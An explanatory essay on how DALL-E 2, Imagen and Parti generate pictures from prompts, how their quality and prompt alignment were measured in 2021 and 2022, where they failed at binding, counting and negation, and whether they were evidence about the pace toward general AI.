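# Text-to-image models of 2022 as evidence about the pace toward general AI

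## What are text-to-image models, and what would make them evidence about general AI?

A text-to-image model is a computer system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt, such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Researchers had been building such systems for several years when, between April and June 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and Google announced Imagen and Parti. Their pictures were good enough to convince some people who follow the field that general AI, a system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, was nearer than they had thought. Critics replied that the same systems got quite simple prompts wrong and might, for instance, put the blue cube on top of the red one.

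### From a prompt to a picture

OpenAI's own researchers used the cube prompt in the DALL-E 2 paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), to show something that their system did badly. The prompt is a good example because it contains only two objects, two colours and one relation.

A neural network works on numbers, so a part of the system called the text encoder first converts the nine words of the prompt into numbers. Its output, an embedding, is a list of numbers (or a sequence of such lists), and a good encoder gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. "A crimson block resting on a blue one" should have an embedding close to that of the cube prompt. If the numbers don't preserve which colour goes with which cube, the part that makes the image cannot recover this from the embedding.

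A text-to-image model can take its text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI presented in 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP's text encoder and image encoder together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption end up close together in a shared space and mismatched pairs end up further apart. A photograph of stacked cubes should therefore be close to the words "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and the distance between any picture and any sentence gives a rough measure of how well they match. The alternative is to take the encoder from a language model trained on text alone. Google's team did this for Imagen, as Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*.

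After the text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, DALL-E 2 and Imagen both use a diffusion model to draw the image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. In training, the developers mix random noise into real pictures, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to nearly hide the picture, and adjust the network until it gets good at estimating the clean original. To make a new picture, they start it on pure noise. The first estimate is poor because there is no original to find, so the program removes only some of the noise, in the direction of that estimate, and runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result. The network also receives the prompt's embedding at every step, so the same starting noise can become cubes under one prompt and a corgi under another.

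Parti is an autoregressive image model whose method comes from language models. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, writes by predicting one token after another. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, typically a word or a piece of one. Images have no ready-made vocabulary, and their raw values make a very long string. Even a small image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, as Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, the Parti paper. A separate network, the image tokenizer, therefore represents the image as a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each taken from a learned list of 8,192. This gives a string of 1,024 image tokens. Parti predicts them row by row, each from the prompt and the tokens before it, so the patches of the upper cube come before those of the lower one. A decoder then turns the finished string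 into pixels. Yu and colleagues compare this procedure to machine translation, with image tokens as the target language.

According to *Image Generation Models*, a technical survey by Shirvani (2026), autoregressive models train stably, but they produce tokens one at a time, which makes them slow and hard to scale to high resolutions. Diffusion models later became the foundation of many systems. In 2022 that outcome was still open, and Google Research presented Imagen and Parti as complementary explorations of the two families. Two rather different methods had produced impressive pictures within about a month of each other, which makes it harder to attribute that year's jump to any single technique.

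### Looking good and being right

Image quality is how good or realistic a picture looks, regardless of the prompt. Prompt alignment is how closely the picture matches what the prompt asked for. Suppose the prompt asks for a red cube on top of a blue one, and the system returns a blue cube on top of a red one, with soft shadows and convincing wood grain. The picture has high image quality but low prompt alignment. Two flat squares, red above blue, would match the prompt more closely but have lower image quality. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) points out that a caption generally fits infinitely many pictures, so the cubes could be glass or painted tin, in a kitchen or on the moon, without reducing alignment.

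The standard automatic score of the period, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures quality but barely measures alignment. To compute it, researchers generate images, usually 30,000, from captions in a public collection of photographs called COCO. They pass these images and the real photographs through an image-recognition network, then compare the averages and spread of the network's internal readings for the two sets. A lower score means a closer resemblance. Because FID compares whole sets, shuffling the generated images so that nearly every one had the wrong caption would not change the score.

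The CLIP score measures alignment by using CLIP to estimate how closely a picture matches its prompt. Saharia and colleagues warn that CLIP is ineffective at counting, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that its embeddings do not explicitly tie a property to its object. If that suspicion is right, the two ways of stacking the cubes could get nearly the same score.

Both teams therefore had people rate image quality and match to the caption separately. In one of Google's tests, raters saw a generated picture next to a real photograph and chose the one that looked more real. In another, they saw one picture with its caption and judged whether the caption described it accurately; "yes" counted 100, "somewhat" 50 and "no" 0. OpenAI had people compare DALL-E 2 with its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, they preferred the newer system 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% for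 matching the caption. These figures measure how often the newer picture won, not by how much, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that photorealism improved more consistently than accuracy.

Improving a picture's alignment with the prompt can even make the picture look worse. The guidance weight in a diffusion system controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. Saharia and colleagues found that raising it improved alignment but made the pictures garish and unnatural, and they devised a correction for this.

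### Compositionality and binding

Much of the later dispute is about one part of alignment, compositionality. In language, this means that the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts and how they are combined. "A red cube on top of a blue cube" and "a blue cube on top of a red cube" contain the same words but describe different scenes. A system that registered only the parts (cubes, red, blue, something on top of something) could not tell the two apart.

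Binding is the narrower task of attaching each property to the right object. OpenAI's 2021 post on the first DALL-E used the example of a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants. To draw it correctly, the model has to match each of the four colours to the right garment. OpenAI reported that as the number of objects in a caption grew, the model tended to confuse which colour belonged to which object, and its success rate fell sharply. Rewording a caption without changing its meaning also often produced no correct pictures.

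A prompt with more objects is harder to get right by chance. A system that always drew one red and one blue cube in a stack, but assigned the colours at random, would get the cube prompt right half the time. Four colours can go on four garments in 24 ways, so a system that assigned those at random would get the hedgehog prompt right about 4% of the time. One correct picture of the cubes is therefore weak evidence of binding, and several correct hedgehog pictures in a row would be much stronger evidence.

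### The systems in order, 2021 and 2022

OpenAI introduced the first DALL-E on 5 January 2021. It was an autoregressive model, which OpenAI described as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network). The technical paper, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), explains that it processed the words of the caption and the tokens of the image as one continuous stream. The public could not enter their own prompts. For each caption, OpenAI's post showed the best 32 of 512 images, as ranked by CLIP.

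DALL-E 2 followed on 6 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s DALL-E 2 image generator creates fantastic images from text-based descriptions*, 2022). OpenAI at first gave access to a limited number of trusted users. Google published the Imagen paper in May and announced Parti in June, but released neither model. For Imagen, Saharia and colleagues cited as reasons the risk of misuse and the harmful stereotypes in training data taken from the web. Most people who first reacted to the three systems were therefore reacting to pictures that somebody else had made. The showcase images in the DALL-E 2 and Parti papers were selected, according to their captions. The Imagen paper also showed samples that were not hand-picked, but outsiders still could not try their own prompts.

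That changed over the summer. On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Midjourney, a rival system, opened to the public the same month; The Decoder's *Midjourney* called it the strongest competitor so far. On 22 August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Willison (2022), a programmer, stressed in the blog post *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that, unlike with DALL-E, anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the whole model and run it at home. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 3 November it opened the system to outside developers, and its *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million people making over 4 million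 images a day.

### When a result counts as evidence

General AI, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Some writers require the performance of an ordinary adult, others that of an expert, and some also require physical skills, so two people who give different dates may be forecasting different things. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that did only scientific research might transform the economy without being general, and a general system might change rather little if it cost too much to run.

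A timeline forecast is an estimate of how likely such a system is to exist by various dates, for example 20% by 2035 and 50% by 2050. An update is a change in those probabilities after new evidence. The question is whether the image models warranted an update and, if so, in which direction.

Being impressive is not enough to make a result evidence. Pick a date to separate "near" from "far", and call the result E. E is evidence that general AI is near only if

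P(E | near) > P(E | far),

that is, only if someone would expect E more strongly in a world where general AI comes before that date than in a world where it comes after. If good pictures from prompts were equally likely by 2022 in both worlds, they should leave the forecast where it was, however astonishing they are to look at. If they were somewhat more likely in the near world, the forecast should move, by an amount that depends on the size of the gap.

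By the same rule, anyone who moves a forecast earlier because these models appeared has to accept that their failure to appear would have been a reason to move it later. E also has to include everything that happened. "Computers can now paint" is a flattering summary of 2022 because it omits that the systems learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images and still had trouble giving two cubes the right colours. Those facts need not have the same probabilities in the two worlds as the paintings do.

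People could look at the same pictures and disagree about P(E | near) and P(E | far) because they interpreted the result differently. One interpretation is that a general method is working. The first DALL-E was a language model with images added to its vocabulary, Parti used the architecture and scaling method of language models, and Imagen used a text encoder from a model trained only on text. If much the same approach can produce both essays and paintings, it may work for many other tasks. OpenAI had described its work in similar terms from the start. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote in January 2021 that a long-term objective of AI was to build networks that understand the world better by learning concepts from both text and images, in a passage reproduced in Dynamically Typed's *DALL·E and CLIP*.

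On the other reading, a narrow skill has improved. Shirvani's survey describes image generators from the past decade, each with its own techniques and characteristic faults, and the 2022 systems continue that series. Making plausible pictures after training on a vast number of captioned ones would then be a specialised ability, like playing chess, and getting better at it would not necessarily bring a machine closer to planning a project or checking a proof.

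Attractive pictures could come from either a general method or a narrow skill. Prompts like the one about the cubes are more useful for telling the two apart. If the method is general, binding errors should become less common as developers scale it up, and correct binding should arrive along with other skills. If the skill is narrow, the pictures could keep getting prettier for years while the colours stay mixed up, or developers could fix the errors with techniques that only help with drawing.

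## How did DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti work, and how good were they?

All three systems turn a prompt into numbers and then turn the numbers into a picture. They differ in what the first stage passes to the second, and therefore in how much they rely on a language model. Image quality improved less steadily than the series of announcements in spring 2022 might suggest. In OpenAI's own tests, DALL-E 2's images were no more photorealistic than those from a system OpenAI had published about four months earlier.

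### DALL-E 2

Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI called their method unCLIP because it runs CLIP's image encoder in reverse. The encoder takes a picture and returns an embedding, which records roughly what the picture shows and in what style. They trained a diffusion model, the decoder, to generate a picture that fits a given embedding. Users type a prompt instead of supplying a picture, so a second network, the prior, produces an image embedding from the caption.

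Write y for the caption, x for the picture and z for the picture's CLIP embedding. The whole design rests on one identity:

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) P(z | y)

The left-hand side is the probability of a picture given a caption, which any text-to-image model has to capture. On the right, the prior models P(z | y) and the decoder models P(x | z, y). The identity is exact because every picture has exactly one CLIP embedding. The probability of getting x therefore equals the probability of getting x together with its z, and the chain rule of probability splits that into the two factors. To make a picture, the program samples a z from the prior and then an x from the decoder.

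With the cube prompt, the prior might produce an embedding that fits a studio photograph of two stacked blocks. The decoder would then fill in details the embedding leaves open, such as the exact angle and the lighting. The decoder also receives the caption, which the team had hoped would help it give each block the right colour, but this made little difference.

CLIP places a caption close to its matching pictures, so the decoder could use the caption's own embedding without a prior. Ramesh and colleagues tried this and got an FID of 16.55 (lower is better). A decoder trained on caption embeddings from the start reached 9.16, and a small version of the full system, with its prior, reached 7.99. Raters preferred the full system to the decoder trained on caption embeddings 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% of the time for matching the caption, with a margin of error of 3.1 points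 on each figure. So the prior made the pictures look somewhat better, but may not have made them match the caption any better.

The prior is itself a diffusion model, with a billion parameters. It turns random numbers into an embedding over 64 steps, does this twice, and keeps whichever result better matches the caption's embedding. The decoder has 3.5 billion parameters and draws at only 64 by 64 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. Two smaller diffusion models, the upsamplers, then enlarge the picture, the first (700 million parameters) to 256 by 256 pixels and the second (300 million) to 1,024 by 1,024. Neither receives the caption, because the team found no benefit in supplying it. They can therefore sharpen the edge of a cube but can't correct its colour to match the caption. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the low resolution of the first picture explained why busy scenes such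 as Times Square lacked detail.

Using CLIP also let DALL-E 2 users make variations of an existing picture without a caption. Encoding the picture and decoding it again produced images with the same subject and style but different incidental details.

### The comparison with GLIDE

The decoder was adapted from GLIDE, a diffusion model that OpenAI had introduced in *GLIDE* (2021) that December. According to *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024), GLIDE runs the caption through a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, and passes the result straight to the image model. GLIDE has no CLIP embedding between them, but it generates images with much the same 3.5-billion-parameter network as unCLIP, so it is a good control for what unCLIP added.

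Ramesh and colleagues had people choose between pictures from DALL-E 2 and GLIDE. Raters preferred DALL-E 2 in 48.9% of comparisons for photorealism, 45.3% for matching the caption, and 70.5% for variety, which they judged from grids of 16 pictures. The margins of error were about three points, so the two systems tied on photorealism, GLIDE followed captions slightly better, and DALL-E 2's pictures were clearly more varied. DALL-E 2 did worse than GLIDE on the cube prompt.

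DALL-E 2's pictures are more diverse than GLIDE's because its prior fixes the content of each picture before guidance acts on the decoder. Raising GLIDE's guidance weight for a green vase of red roses made the pictures converge on similar angles, colours and sizes. In DALL-E 2, stronger guidance improved the lighting and shadows but kept the scenes different.

The 88.8% preference for DALL-E 2's photorealism came from a comparison with the first DALL-E, which was fifteen months older. DALL-E 2 had no advantage in photorealism over GLIDE, which suggests that most of the improvement had already happened by December 2021, rather than in a sudden leap in April 2022. However, OpenAI trained the version behind its public preview for longer, on a larger set of images filtered for attractiveness, so the public samples may have been better than those in this test.

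### Imagen

Google's Imagen uses neither CLIP nor a prior. Its text encoder is T5-XXL, the largest of a family of language models that Google had trained on about 800 gigabytes of web text and no images. Saharia and colleagues froze the encoder's 4.6 billion parameters, so the image training did not change them. The rest of Imagen is a 2-billion-parameter diffusion model that generates a 64-by-64-pixel image and two upsamplers, of 600 million and 400 million parameters, that enlarge it to the same sizes as in DALL-E 2. About 60% of the system's parameters were therefore trained only on text.

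T5-XXL returns a separate embedding for each token of the prompt. Imagen's image model uses all of these embeddings at every step through cross-attention, which lets each region of the picture weight some tokens more heavily than others. Combining them into a single embedding gave noticeably worse results. Both of Imagen's upsamplers also receive the text. The team considered this critical for the second upsampler, which produces the final picture, whereas OpenAI had found no benefit from giving its upsamplers the text. The team trained Imagen on roughly 860 million captioned pictures, 400 million of them from the public LAION collection.

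Imagen depends heavily on a technique called classifier-free guidance, which OpenAI had also used in GLIDE and DALL-E 2. During training, the team blanked out the prompt for 10% of the examples, so one network learned to clean up pictures both with a prompt and without. When Imagen draws, the network makes two estimates of the noise at each step, and the program combines them:

guided estimate = w · ε(prompt) + (1 − w) · ε(no prompt)

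Here ε is the estimated noise and w is the guidance weight. With w = 1, the estimate made without the prompt drops out, so there is no guidance. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Suppose the estimate for one value in the picture is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. A weight of 5 gives 5 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.7, well above both estimates.

That exaggeration also made pictures garish at high weights. Pixel values in the training pictures run from −1 to 1, and strong guidance pushes the network's predicted picture outside that range. Cutting off the excess turns pixels at 1.2 and 1.6 both into 1, so detail disappears. Saharia and colleagues rescaled the values instead. At each step, their program finds a value s such that nearly all the pixels lie between −s and s, cuts off the few outside that range, and divides everything by s if s is greater than 1. With s = 2, the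 two pixels become 0.6 and 0.8, so they remain distinct. This let the team use much higher weights than before without spoiling the picture.

### Which part of Imagen was worth enlarging?

For a forecaster, the most important experiment in the Imagen paper is the one that varied model size, because it links picture quality to progress in language models. Saharia and colleagues kept the image model at 300 million parameters and paired it with five T5 text encoders in turn, from the smallest to T5-XXL. Separately, they enlarged the image model from 300 million to 2 billion parameters, training each version for 400,000 steps. They then generated pictures at 13 guidance weights between 1 and 10 and plotted CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, against FID, which measures image quality. They compared whole curves because a higher weight tends to improve one score at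 the expense of the other. On these curves, a better system matches the prompt more closely at the same image quality.

Enlarging either part improved the curve, and enlarging the text encoder improved it more. Saharia and colleagues published the curves but did not quantify the difference. The comparison was also uneven, because the image model grew about sevenfold while the T5 family ranges from about 60 million to 11 billion parameters (counting the half of each model that Imagen does not use). The experiment therefore shows that a much bigger text encoder helped more than a moderately bigger image model, but it does not show how the two would compare for the same increase in parameters or computation.

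A related test compared T5-XXL with CLIP's text encoder. The two did equally well on automatic scores for COCO captions. On DrawBench, Google's set of harder prompts, raters judged that the pictures made with T5-XXL matched the prompts better in all 11 categories. Saharia and colleagues took this as evidence that language models encode complex prompts better than encoders trained to match pictures with captions. They may well be right, but T5-XXL is also far larger than the CLIP encoder in the test, so size could explain part of the result.

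### Parti at four sizes

Parti is the closest of the three to a language model, and Yu and colleagues built it to find out how well making language models bigger would work for generating pictures. A transformer encoder processes up to 128 text tokens. A transformer decoder then predicts the image tokens, assigning a probability to every possible token at each position. Training raises the probability of the token that the real picture has there. In the largest version, 64 of the 80 layers belong to the decoder, so most of the capacity goes into predicting images. For each prompt, Parti makes 16 pictures, and a separate model similar to CLIP ranks them by how well they match the text.

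Yu and colleagues trained Parti at 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, using the same data and image tokenizer. As the model grew, its FID on COCO fell from 14.10 to 10.71, 8.10 and 7.23. They saw the most significant jump in quality between 750 million and 3 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model sometimes did as well as the largest one, for instance when prompted for an astronaut riding a horse beside a river with water lilies.

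The last step, from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, improved FID by less than one point, so by that measure the returns were shrinking fast. The pictures seemed to improve more than that. When asked for a blue Porsche 356, the 3-billion model drew a clean-looking car that never existed, apparently a mixture of several sports cars from the 1960s, and only the 20-billion model got the car right. The larger model also drew the correct number of cats when asked for four cats around a dog, and it spelled out "Very Deep Learning" on a sign. FID hardly registers such improvements, because one correctly spelled sign has little effect on the statistics of 30,000 pictures of everyday scenes.

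In side-by-side ratings, people preferred the 20-billion-parameter Parti model to the 3-billion-parameter one for 56.8% of prompts on realism and 62.7% on matching the text. The gains were largest for writing and symbols, unusual perspectives and imaginary scenes, and there was no difference for prompts about fruit, vegetables and plants. Google Research's public page about Parti gives 63.2% and 75.9% for this comparison. In the paper, those figures come from a test against a photo search, so the web page overstates the benefit of the larger size.

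Parti also provides a check on Imagen's result about text encoders. Yu and colleagues tried starting from an encoder already trained on text and on captioned pictures, but at 3 billion parameters this helped only marginally. The encoder also got worse at standard language tests while learning to produce images. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the Parti team kept training its encoder while the Imagen team froze T5-XXL, and the whole 3-billion-parameter Parti was smaller than Imagen's text encoder alone. But they suggest that the benefit depends on the size of the language model and how developers attach it, and does not follow automatically from training on text.

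### The failures that Parti's developers listed

Yu and colleagues devoted several pages to what their best Parti model got wrong. Some errors involved the properties of objects and the relations between them. Baseballs turned yellow when the scene also contained tennis balls. When a prompt described a cream-coloured labradoodle and a white cat with black-tipped ears, details of each animal appeared on the other. Parti often placed objects correctly above or below each other, but its left-right placement was usually random.

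Parti could reliably draw up to about seven objects of one kind. When it was asked for ten red apples, the eight highest-ranked pictures contained 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6. Yu and colleagues reported "a near complete failure" when the prompt gave counts for two kinds of object, such as two baseballs beside three tennis balls. Parti also failed at negation, drawing bananas when asked for a plate with no bananas.

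Other errors came from strong associations in the training data. The researchers could not get a picture of a horse riding an astronaut by asking for one directly. They had to ask for a horse sitting on the astronaut's shoulders, and even then most pictures had errors, such as the astronaut riding the horse. A prompt for a soccer ball flying over a bat produced a baseball bat. When asked for the words "Fly an airplane" on a wall, Parti sometimes drew an airplane there instead.

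All of these errors became more likely as prompts got longer. To show how they got their showcase pictures, Yu and colleagues explained how they built a prompt about a sloth and a van. Parti could draw either subject with several details. When the team joined the two descriptions, the best picture was correct only because it left the van out of the frame, and the worst of the top eight was a jumble. The researchers rephrased the prompt and swapped details until they got a good picture. The failure examples were selected too, for their errors. Many are pictures that the ranking model had placed low, and for a good number of these prompts the top-ranked picture was fine.

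The list ends with a comparison to WordsEye, a 2001 program that analysed the grammar of a description and arranged ready-made 3D objects to match. Yu and colleagues note that WordsEye could handle counting, negation, relative size and position precisely, although its pictures were far less varied than Parti's and reflected far less knowledge of the world. Training on billions of images gave Parti its breadth, but it had not yet matched the precision that explicit rules had achieved in a narrow domain two decades earlier.

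### Was Parti "GAN-based"?

Some early descriptions misclassified Parti. The forum post *Google’s new text-to-image model* calls it "GAN-based", in contrast to the diffusion models DALL-E 2 and Imagen, but in the next sentence correctly describes it as a sequence-to-sequence transformer combined with VQGAN.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Many text-to-image systems before 2021 worked this way. Parti does not, but its image tokenizer, which turns pictures into codes, uses part of the method. Early tokenizers produced blurry images when they reconstructed pictures from their codes, as *VQ-Transplant* (2026) recounts. VQGAN fixed this by adding a discriminator during training that penalises unrealistic reconstructions. *Vector-quantized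 Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021) introduced the transformer-based version that Parti uses.

The discriminator is used only during training. As *CLIP-GEN* (2022) explains, developers of a VQGAN then discard it and keep the encoder, the list of codes and the decoder. Parti's small upsampler had the same kind of adversarial training. So GAN methods helped make Parti's pictures sharp, but the transformer, which learned by predicting the next token, determines what goes where in them. This matters when treating Parti as evidence, because "GAN-based" suggests a descendant of older image generators, while the part of Parti that composes the scene is closely related to GPT-3. According to *VQ-Transplant*, modern tokenizers still use adversarial training.

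### The scores of 2021 and 2022

COCO was the usual benchmark for comparing systems. The FID scores below are zero-shot, meaning the developers had not trained the systems on COCO's pictures.

| System | Published | Method | Zero-shot FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | January 2021 | Autoregressive | 17.89 (or about 28) |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | Diffusion | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Diffusion | 10.39 |
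| Imagen | May 2022 | Diffusion | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | Autoregressive | 7.23 |

The first DALL-E's score is uncertain. Saharia and colleagues give 17.89, as does *Imagen*, Google Research's public page about that system. Ramesh and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both give about 28, and Ramesh was also the lead author of the first DALL-E paper. With the higher figure, the improvement over the next year and a half looks about twice as large. Parti's lead of 0.04 over Imagen has no practical significance, especially as Parti's score comes from the best of 16 pictures for each caption, while the Imagen team did no such ranking.

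All three models also got their 2022 scores with a low guidance weight: 1.25 for DALL-E 2's decoder, 1.35 for Imagen's base model and 1.2 for Parti. Strong guidance tends to reduce variety, which worsens FID. Developers turned the weight up when they wanted the closest match to a prompt, so the most striking pictures were not necessarily made with the settings that produced the record scores.

Two checks by Yu and colleagues show that FID only loosely tracks what people see. Random real photographs from COCO's training set scored 2.47, which gives a rough practical minimum. The researchers also built a search system that matched each COCO caption to the closest picture among Parti's roughly four billion training images. It scored 17.97, far worse than Parti, even though it returned existing images that raters found slightly more realistic than Parti's (54.8% against 45.2%). The search tended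 to return the same picture for similar captions, and this repetition worsened its FID score.

In the same check, raters preferred Parti's images to the search results for matching the caption, 55.2% to 44.8%. This result is more interesting than the FID record because it means Parti was doing more than a good lookup in its own training data, even for ordinary scenes.

Imagen's human ratings used 200 COCO captions. For matching the caption, its pictures scored 91.4 out of 100 and the real photographs 91.9, with margins of about 0.4, so raters could hardly separate them. For photorealism, people chose Imagen's picture over the real photograph 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell which was which. Leaving out captions that mention people raised this to 43.9%, because Imagen drew people less convincingly than other subjects. (The running text of the paper has 39.2%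 and 43.6%, a small inconsistency with its own table.)

Imagen's score of 91.4, against 91.9 for real photographs, does not prove that it understood captions as well as a human photographer. COCO captions average about ten words and describe ordinary scenes, such as a bowl of broccoli and apples. A system could get nearly all of these right by drawing the named objects in their usual arrangement. The T5-XXL and CLIP encoders had also looked equally good on COCO, and differed only on harder prompts.

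### DrawBench and PartiPrompts

Google's two teams each wrote a benchmark to deal with this. DrawBench, from the Imagen paper, has 200 prompts in 11 categories. Some categories test a single ability, such as rendering colours ("A black apple and a green backpack"), counting, positioning objects or writing text. Others contain rare words, misspellings or deliberately odd situations like a horse riding an astronaut. Saharia and colleagues also took prompts from OpenAI's first DALL-E paper, from Reddit and from a critical analysis of DALL-E 2 that Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson had published in April 2022. The prompts from that analysis form their own category, which includes a pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring.

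For each prompt, a rater saw eight random pictures from one system and eight from another, and said which set looked better and which fitted the caption better, or that they had no preference. There were 25 raters per category. Imagen beat DALL-E 2 on looks in all 11 categories and on fit to the caption in 7. Its lead was especially large for colours, positions and writing. It beat GLIDE on looks in 10 categories and on fit to the caption in 8. The ratings also confirmed OpenAI's own finding that GLIDE was considerably better than DALL-E 2 at giving objects the right colours.

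PartiPrompts is larger, with more than 1,600 prompts, each labeled with one of 12 subjects and one of 11 kinds of difficulty. For example, "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" is labeled as animals and quantity. About a third of the prompts are easy, some as short as "a rabbit", and about a third are hard. On this set the 20-billion-parameter Parti beat the photo search by 63.2% to 36.8% on realism and by 75.9% to 24.1% on matching the text. The wider margin on matching the text makes sense, because a search can't find a photograph of a scene nobody has photographed.

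Both benchmarks measure which system raters prefer, not how often a system is right. If one system gave the apple and the backpack the correct colours in three pictures out of eight, and its rival in one out of eight, every rater might prefer the first set, and the result would look the same as eight out of eight against none. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged that Imagen and DALL-E 2 both had trouble with the conflicting situations, regardless of which one raters preferred. DrawBench also has only about 18 prompts per category, so a few prompts can decide which system wins a category.

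The two sets of results cannot be combined into a ranking either. In the Parti paper, human raters compared Parti's pictures with those from the photo search, a smaller version of Parti, and XMC-GAN, an older system that had the best FID of any model with public outputs. They preferred Parti's pictures to XMC-GAN's about nine times out of ten. They did not compare Parti with Imagen or DALL-E 2, as a commenter under *Google’s new text-to-image model* pointed out. The closest thing to a success rate in this material comes from the pictures meant to show ten red apples, of which one in eight had the right number.

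## Who was surprised, and who changed a forecast because of the images?

The images surprised many people in 2022. Fewer said the images had anything to do with general AI, and it is hard to find anyone who changed a stated date or probability and cited image models as the reason. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a much-discussed change to her forecast that summer, but mostly for other reasons.

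### What people had expected of creative work

In 2014 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told a Wall Street Journal conference that computers and humans were good at very different things. He said a computer doctor would be better at crunching numbers, but no computer system was anywhere near good at cases that required judgment, creativity or empathy. Altman returned to the conference in October 2023, by then chief executive of OpenAI, and said creativity had been easier for AI than people had thought. Jones (2023) then recalled the 2014 remark in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*.

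Economists had a more systematic version of the same view. In their 2013 study of which American jobs computers could take over, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University named three bottlenecks to automation: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and what they called perception and manipulation, which includes handling irregular objects in a cluttered room.

On the day DALL-E 2 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and then maybe someday creative work. He wrote that it now looked as if the order would be reversed.

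Altman was right that people had expected little of AI in creative work, and he had shared that view. The claim that everyone expected physical work to be automated first is weaker, since Frey and Osborne had listed dexterous manual work, as well as creative work, among the bottlenecks to automation. Altman had already stopped putting physical work first by March 2021, a year before DALL-E 2. In an essay that the media scholar Dave Karpf quotes at length, he predicted that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything, including scientific discovery, in the decades after that. His timetable did not mention art, although OpenAI had presented the first DALL-E only two months earlier.

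Altman argued that Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, was still very far from writing a full program, whereas DALL-E 2 could produce a complete work. That is true if "creative work" means a single picture, but an illustrator must also follow the brief, and a client who needed exactly ten apples would have had trouble with any of the 2022 systems. Still, people did lose confidence that illustrators' jobs were secure. Stephan (2022) wrote that August that the occupation had seemed reasonably safe until recently, because only a human could turn ordinary verbal instructions into a work of art that fulfilled them.

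The best measure of surprise would be a forecast, made before 2022, of the year a computer would draw well from a description. Neither Altman nor Frey and Osborne made one. "Nowhere near" could mean ten years or fifty, so it is impossible to say how far ahead of schedule the pictures arrived. Surprise would also depend on when the forecaster had last looked at the field. Raters found DALL-E 2 no more photorealistic than GLIDE, so someone who had seen the first DALL-E in January 2021 and GLIDE that December had much less reason to be surprised in April 2022 than someone who had ignored the field since 2014.

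### People who were impressed

Most of the early coverage treated DALL-E 2 as a remarkable product. The internet was going "absolutely wild" for it, according to Creative Bloq's *AI art generator provokes horror and awe online*. Quartz, more drily, asked what OpenAI had to show for seven years of work and $2 billion, half of it from Microsoft to develop general AI, and answered that it had, for one thing, a really excellent picture of an astronaut riding a horse.

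Casey Newton, a technology journalist, had access to DALL-E 2 for a week in June. In Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, he compared the experience to his first encounters with YouTube, Uber and Shazam, and said that nearly every result made him curse out loud and laugh. When he asked for a cinnamon bun with googly eyes, some buns had plastic-looking eyes, some had gaps in the frosting for eyes, and one had miniature cinnamon rolls for eyes. Still, he thought it seemed wrong to call any of this creative, since the pictures were "nothing more than probabilistic guesses". He went on to discuss worries about illustrators' jobs, copyright and faked images. He mentioned that OpenAI's mission was to build general AI, but did not suggest that DALL-E 2 had brought it closer.

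In *Hello DALL-E!*, Ava Kiai called the system "a powerful little parlor trick", but she also thought it represented real progress because it could respond sensibly to requests that were not in its training data. She quoted Peter Harrison, who directs the Centre for Music and Science at Cambridge. He pointed out that most users could write the kind of text GPT-3 produced, but could not make such pictures without extensive artistic training.

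If Harrison is right, some of the astonishment came from viewers comparing the machine's drawing ability with their own. That comparison is a poor guide to how general the machine is. A pocket calculator also does things that most people can't do without long practice, and nobody considers it a step toward general AI. The comparison may also explain why DALL-E 2 impressed the public more than GPT-3 had, even though GPT-3 could do a much wider range of tasks.

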